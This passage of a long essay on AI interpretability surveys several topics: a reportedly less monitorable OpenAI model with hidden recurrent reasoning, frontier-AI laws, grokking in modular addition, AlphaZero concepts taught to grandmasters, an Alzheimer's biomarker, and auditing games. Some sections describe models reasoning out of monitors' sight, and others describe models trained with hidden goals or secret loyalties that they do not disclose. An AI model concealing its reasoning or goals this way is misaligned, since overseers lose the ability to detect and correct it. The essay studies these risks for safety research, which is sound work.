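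Korbak and colleagues had cited research on a similar technique as an example of what could make reasoning unreadable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the paper, wrote that the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which collects the reactions, Greenblatt was mostly worried that OpenAI would later increase the amount of hidden reasoning. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

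Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. One researcher, xuan, compared the change to adding more layers, and said it would be much more worrying if a model did the equivalent of about 100 ordinary passes before each token. Several alarmed researchers became less worried after Pachocki's reply. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders can't easily check the comparison. When Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred him to Pachocki's post.

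Two days after the leak, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devoted nearly 30 pages to monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI published its results, as the 2025 paper had asked. However, the headings in that part of the card all concern tests and their results, not the choice of architecture, and the public first heard about recurrent depth from the leak.

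OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's greater ability, not to recurrence. *Astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on this, because the drop was larger than expected from earlier trends. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, but so does better training on text. The company expects more intelligent models to be generally harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) likewise notes that hidden reasoning increases as ordinary language models grow. If these findings are right, developers could lose much of the monitorability that Korbak and colleagues wanted to keep, even without changing the architecture.

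It is unclear whether the request affected architecture. Pachocki defended Astra by giving a figure for its depth, which suggests that OpenAI sees depth as something to limit. This fits the request. But Pachocki co-wrote the paper, and he says OpenAI has worked to preserve readable reasoning since its first reasoning models, which came before the paper. He might have made the same choice without the request. The episode is some evidence that a senior insider can keep readable reasoning under consideration when a company changes its architecture, but it is hardly evidence that an academic or an auditor could do the same.

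OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not specified the limit. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed a frontier model that reasons in hidden states instead of text, but describes competitive reasons for companies to build one. The DiffusionGemma paper expresses more doubt that developers will, because models learn to reason in language so thoroughly that moving them away from it would probably take a lot of further training. Korbak, who joined OpenAI after the 2025 paper, wants the leading labs to commit together never to train such a model at frontier scale.

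If one of them does, researchers without influence over the design will depend even more on post-hoc methods. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden fault in a latent-reasoning model. A probe on the model's internal states detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. This is encouraging, but a planted fault is easier to find than one nobody expects.

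### Could the law reach architecture?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, outlines the main duties under the New York and California laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law in July 2026.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
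| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

None of these duties requires a particular architecture. A company could apparently switch to hidden reasoning and still comply, provided it published a framework, reported incidents and underwent its audits. The laws might still influence the choice of architecture indirectly. A company whose published framework relied on reading chains of thought would have to revise the framework if that method stopped working, and an auditor might ask whether the method still worked. Any such influence would depend on what the company promised and how auditors interpret their job.

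Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, the kind of monitorability report the 2025 paper requested becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office. Regulators would then know more about how readable a model's reasoning is, but the filing would not give them a say in the model's design.

Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to require companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, because it isn't clear what such a law should require. He would rather governments make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. A law requiring transparent architectures would face the same difficulty, since there is no agreed way to measure transparency and pruned circuits can be misleading.

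Since the dispute over Astra, some people at OpenAI have called for stronger oversight. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that companies' voluntary safety frameworks should become mandatory standards for continuing development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, wants legislation under which independent experts would scrutinise architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. Winter (2026) makes a legal case in *Suspicious Minds* that AI should not become harder to scrutinise as it becomes more capable.

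*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* more specifically proposes letting qualified outsiders see the relevant parts of a model's architecture, so they can check whether it has ways to reason other than writing and whether it still needs to write to solve hard problems. With that access, an outsider could have verified Pachocki's figure for Astra's depth. The paper accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to be reluctant. Inspection would also give outsiders information but no veto over the design.

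Governments could instead make it easier for companies to accept a design that needs more compute. Amodei argues that restricting chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a one-year lead would offset a 5-fold compute penalty and a two-year lead a 25-fold one. Neither would be enough for today's weight-sparse models, though either might be enough for a much more efficient design. A national lead also wouldn't stop American companies from competing with one another.

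The law already discourages opaque models in some uses. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where lenders must by law explain their decisions and so cannot adopt a model that nobody can interpret. Such rules give developers a commercial reason to build more transparent models, and the government doesn't have to choose an architecture. But the rules apply only where a model makes a regulated decision, so they don't give that reason to a company that uses a frontier model for its own research.

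## What can be learned from a trained network that no designer knew?

Researchers put up with dense networks because of competitive pressure and lack of influence, but the hope of discovery also gives them a reason to want such networks. A designer can write in only what people already know, while a network that learns its own methods may arrive at concepts and algorithms that nobody had thought of. If researchers can extract these, the knowledge is valuable whether or not it makes AI safer. This was the idea behind microscope AI. Researchers have since extracted an arithmetic method, some chess ideas and a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease from trained networks, though not all of this was new.

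### Addition on a circle

The arithmetic method comes from a network small enough to understand almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on *modular addition*, which is addition on a loop, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their loop had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

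The network was trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, each with its answer. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, nobody gave it the rules of addition or a definition of the modulo operation. The inputs were just 113 symbols, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55.

The network first memorised the training pairs, soon getting every one right but doing badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late, abrupt improvement *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights to find out what had changed.

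They found that the network arranges the numbers around a circle. If the loop has p numbers, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then does the following:

1. It converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
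3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and computes the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. The network doesn't need to divide or work out a remainder, because going past a full turn leads back to the start of the circle.

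For a small example, take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. Each number is 72 degrees further round than the one before, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees. The cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and the sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first identity gives (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the position of the number 2. The scores are:

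| Possible answer c | Angle left after turning back | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | −72° | 0.309 |
| 4 | −144° | −0.809 |

The highest score belongs to 2, and 3 + 4 = 7 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

One circle would not separate the answers well on a loop of 113 numbers. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. All five scores peak at the right answer and tend to cancel out elsewhere. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

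Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The weights that convert the last layer of neurons into scores matched sines and cosines of the five frequencies, with an error of less than 0.55 percent. The network did no better than guessing when the team removed those frequencies, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This meets Goh's standard of replacing the original with no loss of accuracy.

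Once the team knew which frequencies mattered, they could also go back to earlier stages of training and measure how much the network relied on those frequencies. The network had been steadily developing the circular method while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy improved suddenly later, as the network got rid of its memorised answers. Barez and colleagues describe later work by researchers who treated memorising and generalising as competing circuits, and correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalise.

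Nobody designed the algorithm, which Nanda has described as unexpectedly beautiful. But the mathematics is old, and the team could recognise it because they had learned it elsewhere. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), other researchers found that some transformers solve the same problem with a different method, called Pizza, which was unfamiliar to people but still understandable. Neither method is much help in understanding other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up paper, calls the use of Fourier transforms (the mathematics of splitting a pattern into waves) elegant but specific to modular addition. The case therefore shows that people can recover an algorithm nobody wrote, but not that they can recover one they would not have recognised.

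### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a better test of that, because AlphaZero plays better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found that the network's internal representations match many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025), some of the same researchers extracted concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

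AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The team assumed that when AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another, some concept explains the preference, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in activation space. They compared the activations along the preferred continuation, z⁺, with those along a rejected one, z⁻, and required that

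v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as present in the line AlphaZero chose as in the alternative. For plans that avoid something, the team reversed the inequality. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the team chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, which has mostly zero entries. The team did not have to specify the concept beforehand.

Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To favour advanced ideas, the team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could help a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should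 help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

To test for novelty, the researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between people. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. Concepts that pass the test are poorly represented in the sampled human games, but some player may still have thought of them.

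*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, next studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

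| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which tempts Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. Black's pawn move leaves the king more exposed. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but the long-term plan that AlphaZero built on this idea surprised them.

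Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero finds such plans because it never learned the rules of thumb that guide people, such as getting the king to safety early. One grandmaster seems to have failed to learn a concept because of such rules. In the later puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space and left its king in the centre. The grandmaster rejected the move because it let Black keep extra material.

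Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and all of them received the teaching, so there was no comparison group of grandmasters who simply had more practice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think this is less likely with experts who search for such moves anyway. The later puzzles may also have been easier for some of the players.

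The researchers also can't say exactly what the concepts are. Their method gives no written description, and they warn that putting the concepts into words tends to oversimplify them. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, as players had been doing for years. People watching its games had noticed, for instance, that it often advances pawns at the edges of the board. The activations helped researchers choose which positions to put together in a lesson, but they didn't translate AlphaZero's knowledge into something people can read.

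### How often has this worked?

Go players had a similar opportunity. In the review of Hubinger's post mentioned earlier, Daniel Filan wrote that strong Go programs had changed how people judged standard corner sequences and had made games easier to review. But people learned these things from the programs' moves and their estimates of who was winning. To Filan's knowledge, looking inside the networks had produced no new Go knowledge, although a few researchers had tried to visualise them. Nobody knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go where people could easily check. Filan could not tell whether researchers had tried and failed or had hardly tried.

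The chess study came later and partly resolves that doubt. But when Nanda discussed it with 80,000 Hours in 2025, he said it was the only example he knew of anyone extracting superhuman knowledge from a network, and that "it was a big pain". He still found it impressive, because extracting such knowledge might have turned out to be impossible.

Nanda also thinks chess is easier than other subjects in many ways. People have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers have a good idea of what players already know. Checking whether a move is good is much easier than checking a claim in medicine. Grandmasters are also unusually good at picking up a pattern from a few examples, whereas a biologist shown four strings of DNA would probably not learn much from them.

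### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Much of the recent effort has nevertheless gone into biology. A model trained on DNA learns from more data than any person could read, and it cannot describe its ideas in words. Researchers can ask a language model to explain itself, even if the explanation is unreliable, but studying a DNA model's internals may be the only way to find out what it has learned. Goodfire, which is studying such models with the Mayo Clinic, hopes that they have captured biological patterns "beyond current human understanding".

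The most striking result so far comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with Prima Mente. Prima Mente had trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help to control which genes are active. Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente used the model's activations to build a classifier that predicts from a blood sample whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. The classifier's training data came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

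The classifier worked, but nobody knew what it was responding to. Goodfire's researchers first used probes, which showed that Pleiades accurately recorded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. Probes can't show whether the classifier uses that information, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length.

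To check the finding, the researchers built a much simpler model that did not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. They put these into a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measures into a probability. They then tested this model and several alternatives on 25 people from a separate study. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

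| Information used | Score on the separate study | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The final classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that the signal is not common to all diseases of this kind.

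The test included only 25 people, so the intervals are wide and overlap heavily, and we can't conclude from it that fragment length is better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. Larger trials were under way when the company published its results. Until they succeed, the use of fragment length for diagnosis remains a promising hypothesis.

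Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells interpretability. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* presents the research as a customer story for Goodfire's platform. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). In the research report, Goodfire describes its contribution more modestly as "hypothesis triage", meaning that scientists used the model's internals to help choose which of many possible signals to investigate first.

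That seems a fair description. Apparently nobody had systematically studied the length of DNA fragments in blood for Alzheimer's disease, and the people who examined the model had expected to find something else. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, though, so someone might have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades.

### Would people understand what they found?

Fragment length is easy to understand once someone points it out. The chess concepts were harder, and a more capable network might use concepts that nobody can follow. Olah's early conjecture addresses this possibility. He expected the readability of models to change with their ability in four stages:

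- **Very simple models**, such as linear regressions, are easy to read.
- **Somewhat better models** are confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and make do with muddled substitutes.
- **Models approaching human ability** have crisper concepts. Olah found Inception v1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image network.
- **Models beyond human ability** still have crisp concepts, but increasingly alien ones.

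When someone asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, belonged on this curve, Olah said he could only speculate. He assumed it had abstractions that Go players lacked, but hoped that people could learn them with effort. He thought alien concepts would take more and more work to understand, rather than suddenly becoming impossible, and would be very useful to anyone who mastered them. The chess study fits this description, since some of the world's best players learned some of AlphaZero's ideas with difficulty.

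However, the study provides little evidence about how much of AlphaZero people could understand, because the team kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar or useless, but the team might also have discarded any that people couldn't understand.

Filan considered the evidence for the conjecture weak. Better image classifiers appear to use more human concepts, but researchers did not know in detail how the networks built them. When researchers searched widely for the image that most activated a neuron, they often found an unrecognizable one, suggesting they had misunderstood the neuron. Anthropic's 2022 experiments don't support the conjecture either, because neurons in the largest ordinary language model were no easier to interpret than those in smaller ones, though superposition might have hidden clear concepts.

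Hubinger doubted the last stage for another reason. The concepts might look alien only to an unaided person, and people with AI assistants might keep up for longer. Such help could work for discovery, where scientists can test a suggestion whatever its source, but it is riskier for auditing, because the auditor would have to trust the assistants.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more general reason for optimism, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference to things far away. A room contains an astronomical number of air molecules, but someone in the next room needs to know little more than the temperature and pressure. If X is the full state of a system, Y is something distant, and f(X) is a short summary, then f is a good abstraction when

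P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

A summary of X can be enough to predict Y as well as someone who knows everything about X. Wentworth hypothesises that the world is full of such summaries, that human concepts mostly correspond to them, and that many different kinds of mind will converge on them. If he is right, a network trained on data from the same world should learn concepts that people recognise.

AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess concepts is good evidence for this sort of convergence, and so are the curve detectors that Olah's team found in several vision networks. The evidence from modular addition is mixed. *Clustering and Alignment* reports that the networks all arranged the numbers in circles but then used one of two different algorithms. Networks may therefore share concepts but use different methods, so an auditor needs to understand both.

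The hypothesis also gives researchers less reason to hope for discoveries. If networks and people always arrived at the same concepts, researchers would find networks easy to read but would learn nothing new from them. Fragment length suggests how a network could be both readable and informative. It is a simple summary that anyone can understand, but it matters in data that few people had examined with Alzheimer's disease in mind. People may learn the most from networks trained on data that people haven't examined, even if those networks use only concepts that people can understand.

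Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi state the underlying assumption most directly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they call it the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The principle is that "alien" concepts, which affect a machine's behaviour but which people could never understand, don't matter much. Some other concepts may be unfamiliar, but people can learn them with effort and good explanations. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the machine's behaviour, provided the machine falls within some class of "explanatory complexity". The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

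They compare this to the basic result that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps, similarly, any mind above some threshold can understand any other. But they don't define the complexity class, and they offer the principle as a conjecture without arguing that it is true. They think most mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that researchers should reconsider their priorities if someone disproves it.

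Even if the comparison with computers is sound, people might be able to understand a network in principle but never finish doing so. An old pocket calculator with enough extra memory might likewise imitate a modern supercomputer, but it would take an absurdly long time. The weak form is also more useful to scientists than to auditors. A biologist who understands most of a model can still use it to make discoveries, while an auditor looking for deception may miss it in the part that nobody understands.

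None of this gives transparent models an obvious advantage. If capable systems need alien concepts, a weight-sparse network would need them too. People could trace every connection to a neuron and still not know what the neuron represented.

### Could a transparent model make the same discoveries?

Whether a transparent model can reveal something its designers didn't know depends on what makes it transparent. A concept bottleneck with a fixed list cannot reveal a concept that isn't on the list. If Prima Mente had restricted its classifier to signals that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's disease, the classifier could have used methylation but not fragment length. AlphaZero found its unconventional plans partly because nobody had told it what good chess looks like. Guide Labs tries to avoid the limits of a fixed list by letting Steerling learn concepts of its own, but someone still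 has to work out what those concepts mean, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Structural constraints are more promising because they leave the network free to learn its own features. A constraint can even lead a network to a better algorithm. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with *weight decay*, which continually shrinks the weights, and found that without such pressure towards simplicity the network never progressed from memorising to the circular method. Weight decay is a much milder constraint than setting nearly every weight to zero, and it doesn't make networks readable by itself.

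The main obstacle is again ability. Researchers could learn from AlphaZero only because it was better than the grandmasters, and they would have learned little from a transparent version too weak to beat them. OpenAI's sparse training already runs into problems at sizes far below that of Pleiades. However, a laboratory might run its model on a few thousand samples, while a company selling chatbots handles billions of requests, so the laboratory could accept a design that was many times slower if it made the results easier to understand.

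Researchers could also use both kinds of model. Goodfire needed a large, opaque network to notice fragment length, but the test it built afterwards is a logistic regression with 11 inputs, the kind of model that Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. If the larger trials succeed, a clinic could use the regression without running Pleiades.

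## Has reverse engineering delivered enough to justify the choice?

Olah's main reason for taking trained networks apart was to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. That may require understanding nearly all of a model, which nobody has come close to doing with a large language model. Researchers have had smaller successes, finding a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, tracing some of the steps behind individual answers, and using a model's activations to repair a safety test that had stopped working. They disagree about how much of this depended on reverse engineering.

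### Searching for a hidden goal

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played a version of Olah's auditing game with a language model. They gave the model a hidden goal through extra training that used invented documents. Other researchers, who didn't know the goal, then tried to discover it. Because the goal was known to those who had set up the game, they could check whether an audit had succeeded, which is usually impossible when a fault arises by accident.

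In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind considers the game a fair test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model. The team has lost much of its enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders but still considers them useful for tasks such as extracting a hidden goal. An autoencoder's dictionary may contain a feature for something the auditor had never thought of.

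It is less clear that auditors need to look inside the model. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for practising audits. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring too readily to the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's answers, the most effective of which used other language models to write varied prompts.

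Planted behaviours were also much easier to detect in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour, so the model in Anthropic's game may have been fairly easy to audit. But such behaviours show up in a model's answers once someone finds the right prompt, which favours prompting over studying activations. Activations would matter more if a model detected the audit and behaved well throughout.

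### Tracing one answer at a time

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) takes on a harder job, which is to show how a model arrived at a particular answer. The method has three main steps:

1. Researchers put a cross-layer transcoder, with its readable features, in place of the model's layers of neurons. The result is called a *replacement model*.
2. They run the replacement model on one prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that each attention head looks at the same words as it did in the original model.
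3. With attention fixed, features affect one another in a simple, linear way. If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to that feature. The researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph* leading from the prompt to the answer.

Reverse engineering has produced real discoveries about networks that nobody designed to be readable. Researchers developed one method on an 18-layer model and then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights the finding that Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three different languages. Nanda's team also credits interpretability with discovering that models plan ahead without being asked to, and that they keep track of which people and things they can recall facts about.

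But the graphs leave a lot out. In the Ada Lovelace example, a graph with fixed attention could show that "Lovelace" came from earlier in the text, but not why the attention head attended to it, which is the clever part of the circuit. The replacement model is also a rough copy. Even with the largest transcoder, its most likely next word matched the original model's on only 50 percent of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' notes on the paper, *Circuit Tracing*. When Anthropic released its tools publicly, it wrote in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

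Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can help an investigator look for the cause of a suspicious answer they already have. It is less useful for checking whether a model will ever behave dangerously. An auditor would first have to guess a prompt that triggers the behavior, and the model's answer would then reveal it without the graph.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into something people could read. The team mostly judged its work by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but although the scores improved, it was unclear what a slightly smaller error allowed anyone to do.

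Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to the same team, therefore tried the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of the model's activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The alternative was to give the probe a few of the autoencoder's features instead of h, which the team expected to work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe that uses raw activations might learn accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas one that uses a feature for harmful intent should keep working when the wording changes.

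It did worse. The team concluded that linear probes take little compute and work very well, and announced in March 2025 that it was making fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

Another group got much the same result on a wide range of datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers had wanted autoencoders to win. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising results that disappeared when they tried hard to find a good simple method for comparison.

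These findings count against the idea that researchers must split a network into features before they can do anything useful with it. They don't favour transparent architectures, because the probes that performed best also used the activations of an ordinary dense model.

But a probe can detect only what someone has trained it to detect, so Nanda's team still sees a use for autoencoders. It advises collecting examples when researchers have something specific to study, and using autoencoders to discover things they did not expect.

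### Several explanations for one network

Explanations of a network may pass the field's tests and still contradict one another. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

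| A | B | At least one | Not both | A only | B only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method requires a 1 in both the third and fourth columns, and the second requires a 1 in either the fifth or the sixth. The methods give the same answers but calculate different intermediate values, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

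The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it exhaustively for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps of each method. They tested each group by changing a step in the method, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so by this standard the network was using both.

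They also tried the opposite approach of finding a circuit first and then interpreting it. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 across all the circuits.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow them to one either. A somewhat more realistic network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

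Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models. One of their results gives some reason for hope. When they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four functions, presumably because the network had fewer neurons to spare. A language model has to do far more things with its neurons. But the researchers think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show why.

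Whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation depends on how the explanation will be used. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour can likewise use any explanation that gives the right results. But an auditor needs to know how the model will behave on untested prompts, and two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree there.

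This difficulty also arises in weight-sparse transformers, where Drori's pruning procedure found circuits that did a task well but weren't the ones the model used.

### Too complex to take apart?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the whole aim is mistaken. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through countless weak connections. Scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking air molecules, and few psychologists explain behavior by adding up the effects of neurons.

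One argument against reverse engineering is that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out too much. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

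Olah had the Linux kernel in mind and never expected the explanation to be that short. Engineers can read such code one piece at a time, which resolves the point about memory but not the one about unusual cases, because an auditor who reads one piece has to be sure that nothing elsewhere changes what it does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record, and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their better examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle a particular task, but the components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Saliency maps are a weaker example because they are not mechanistic interpretability in Olah's sense.

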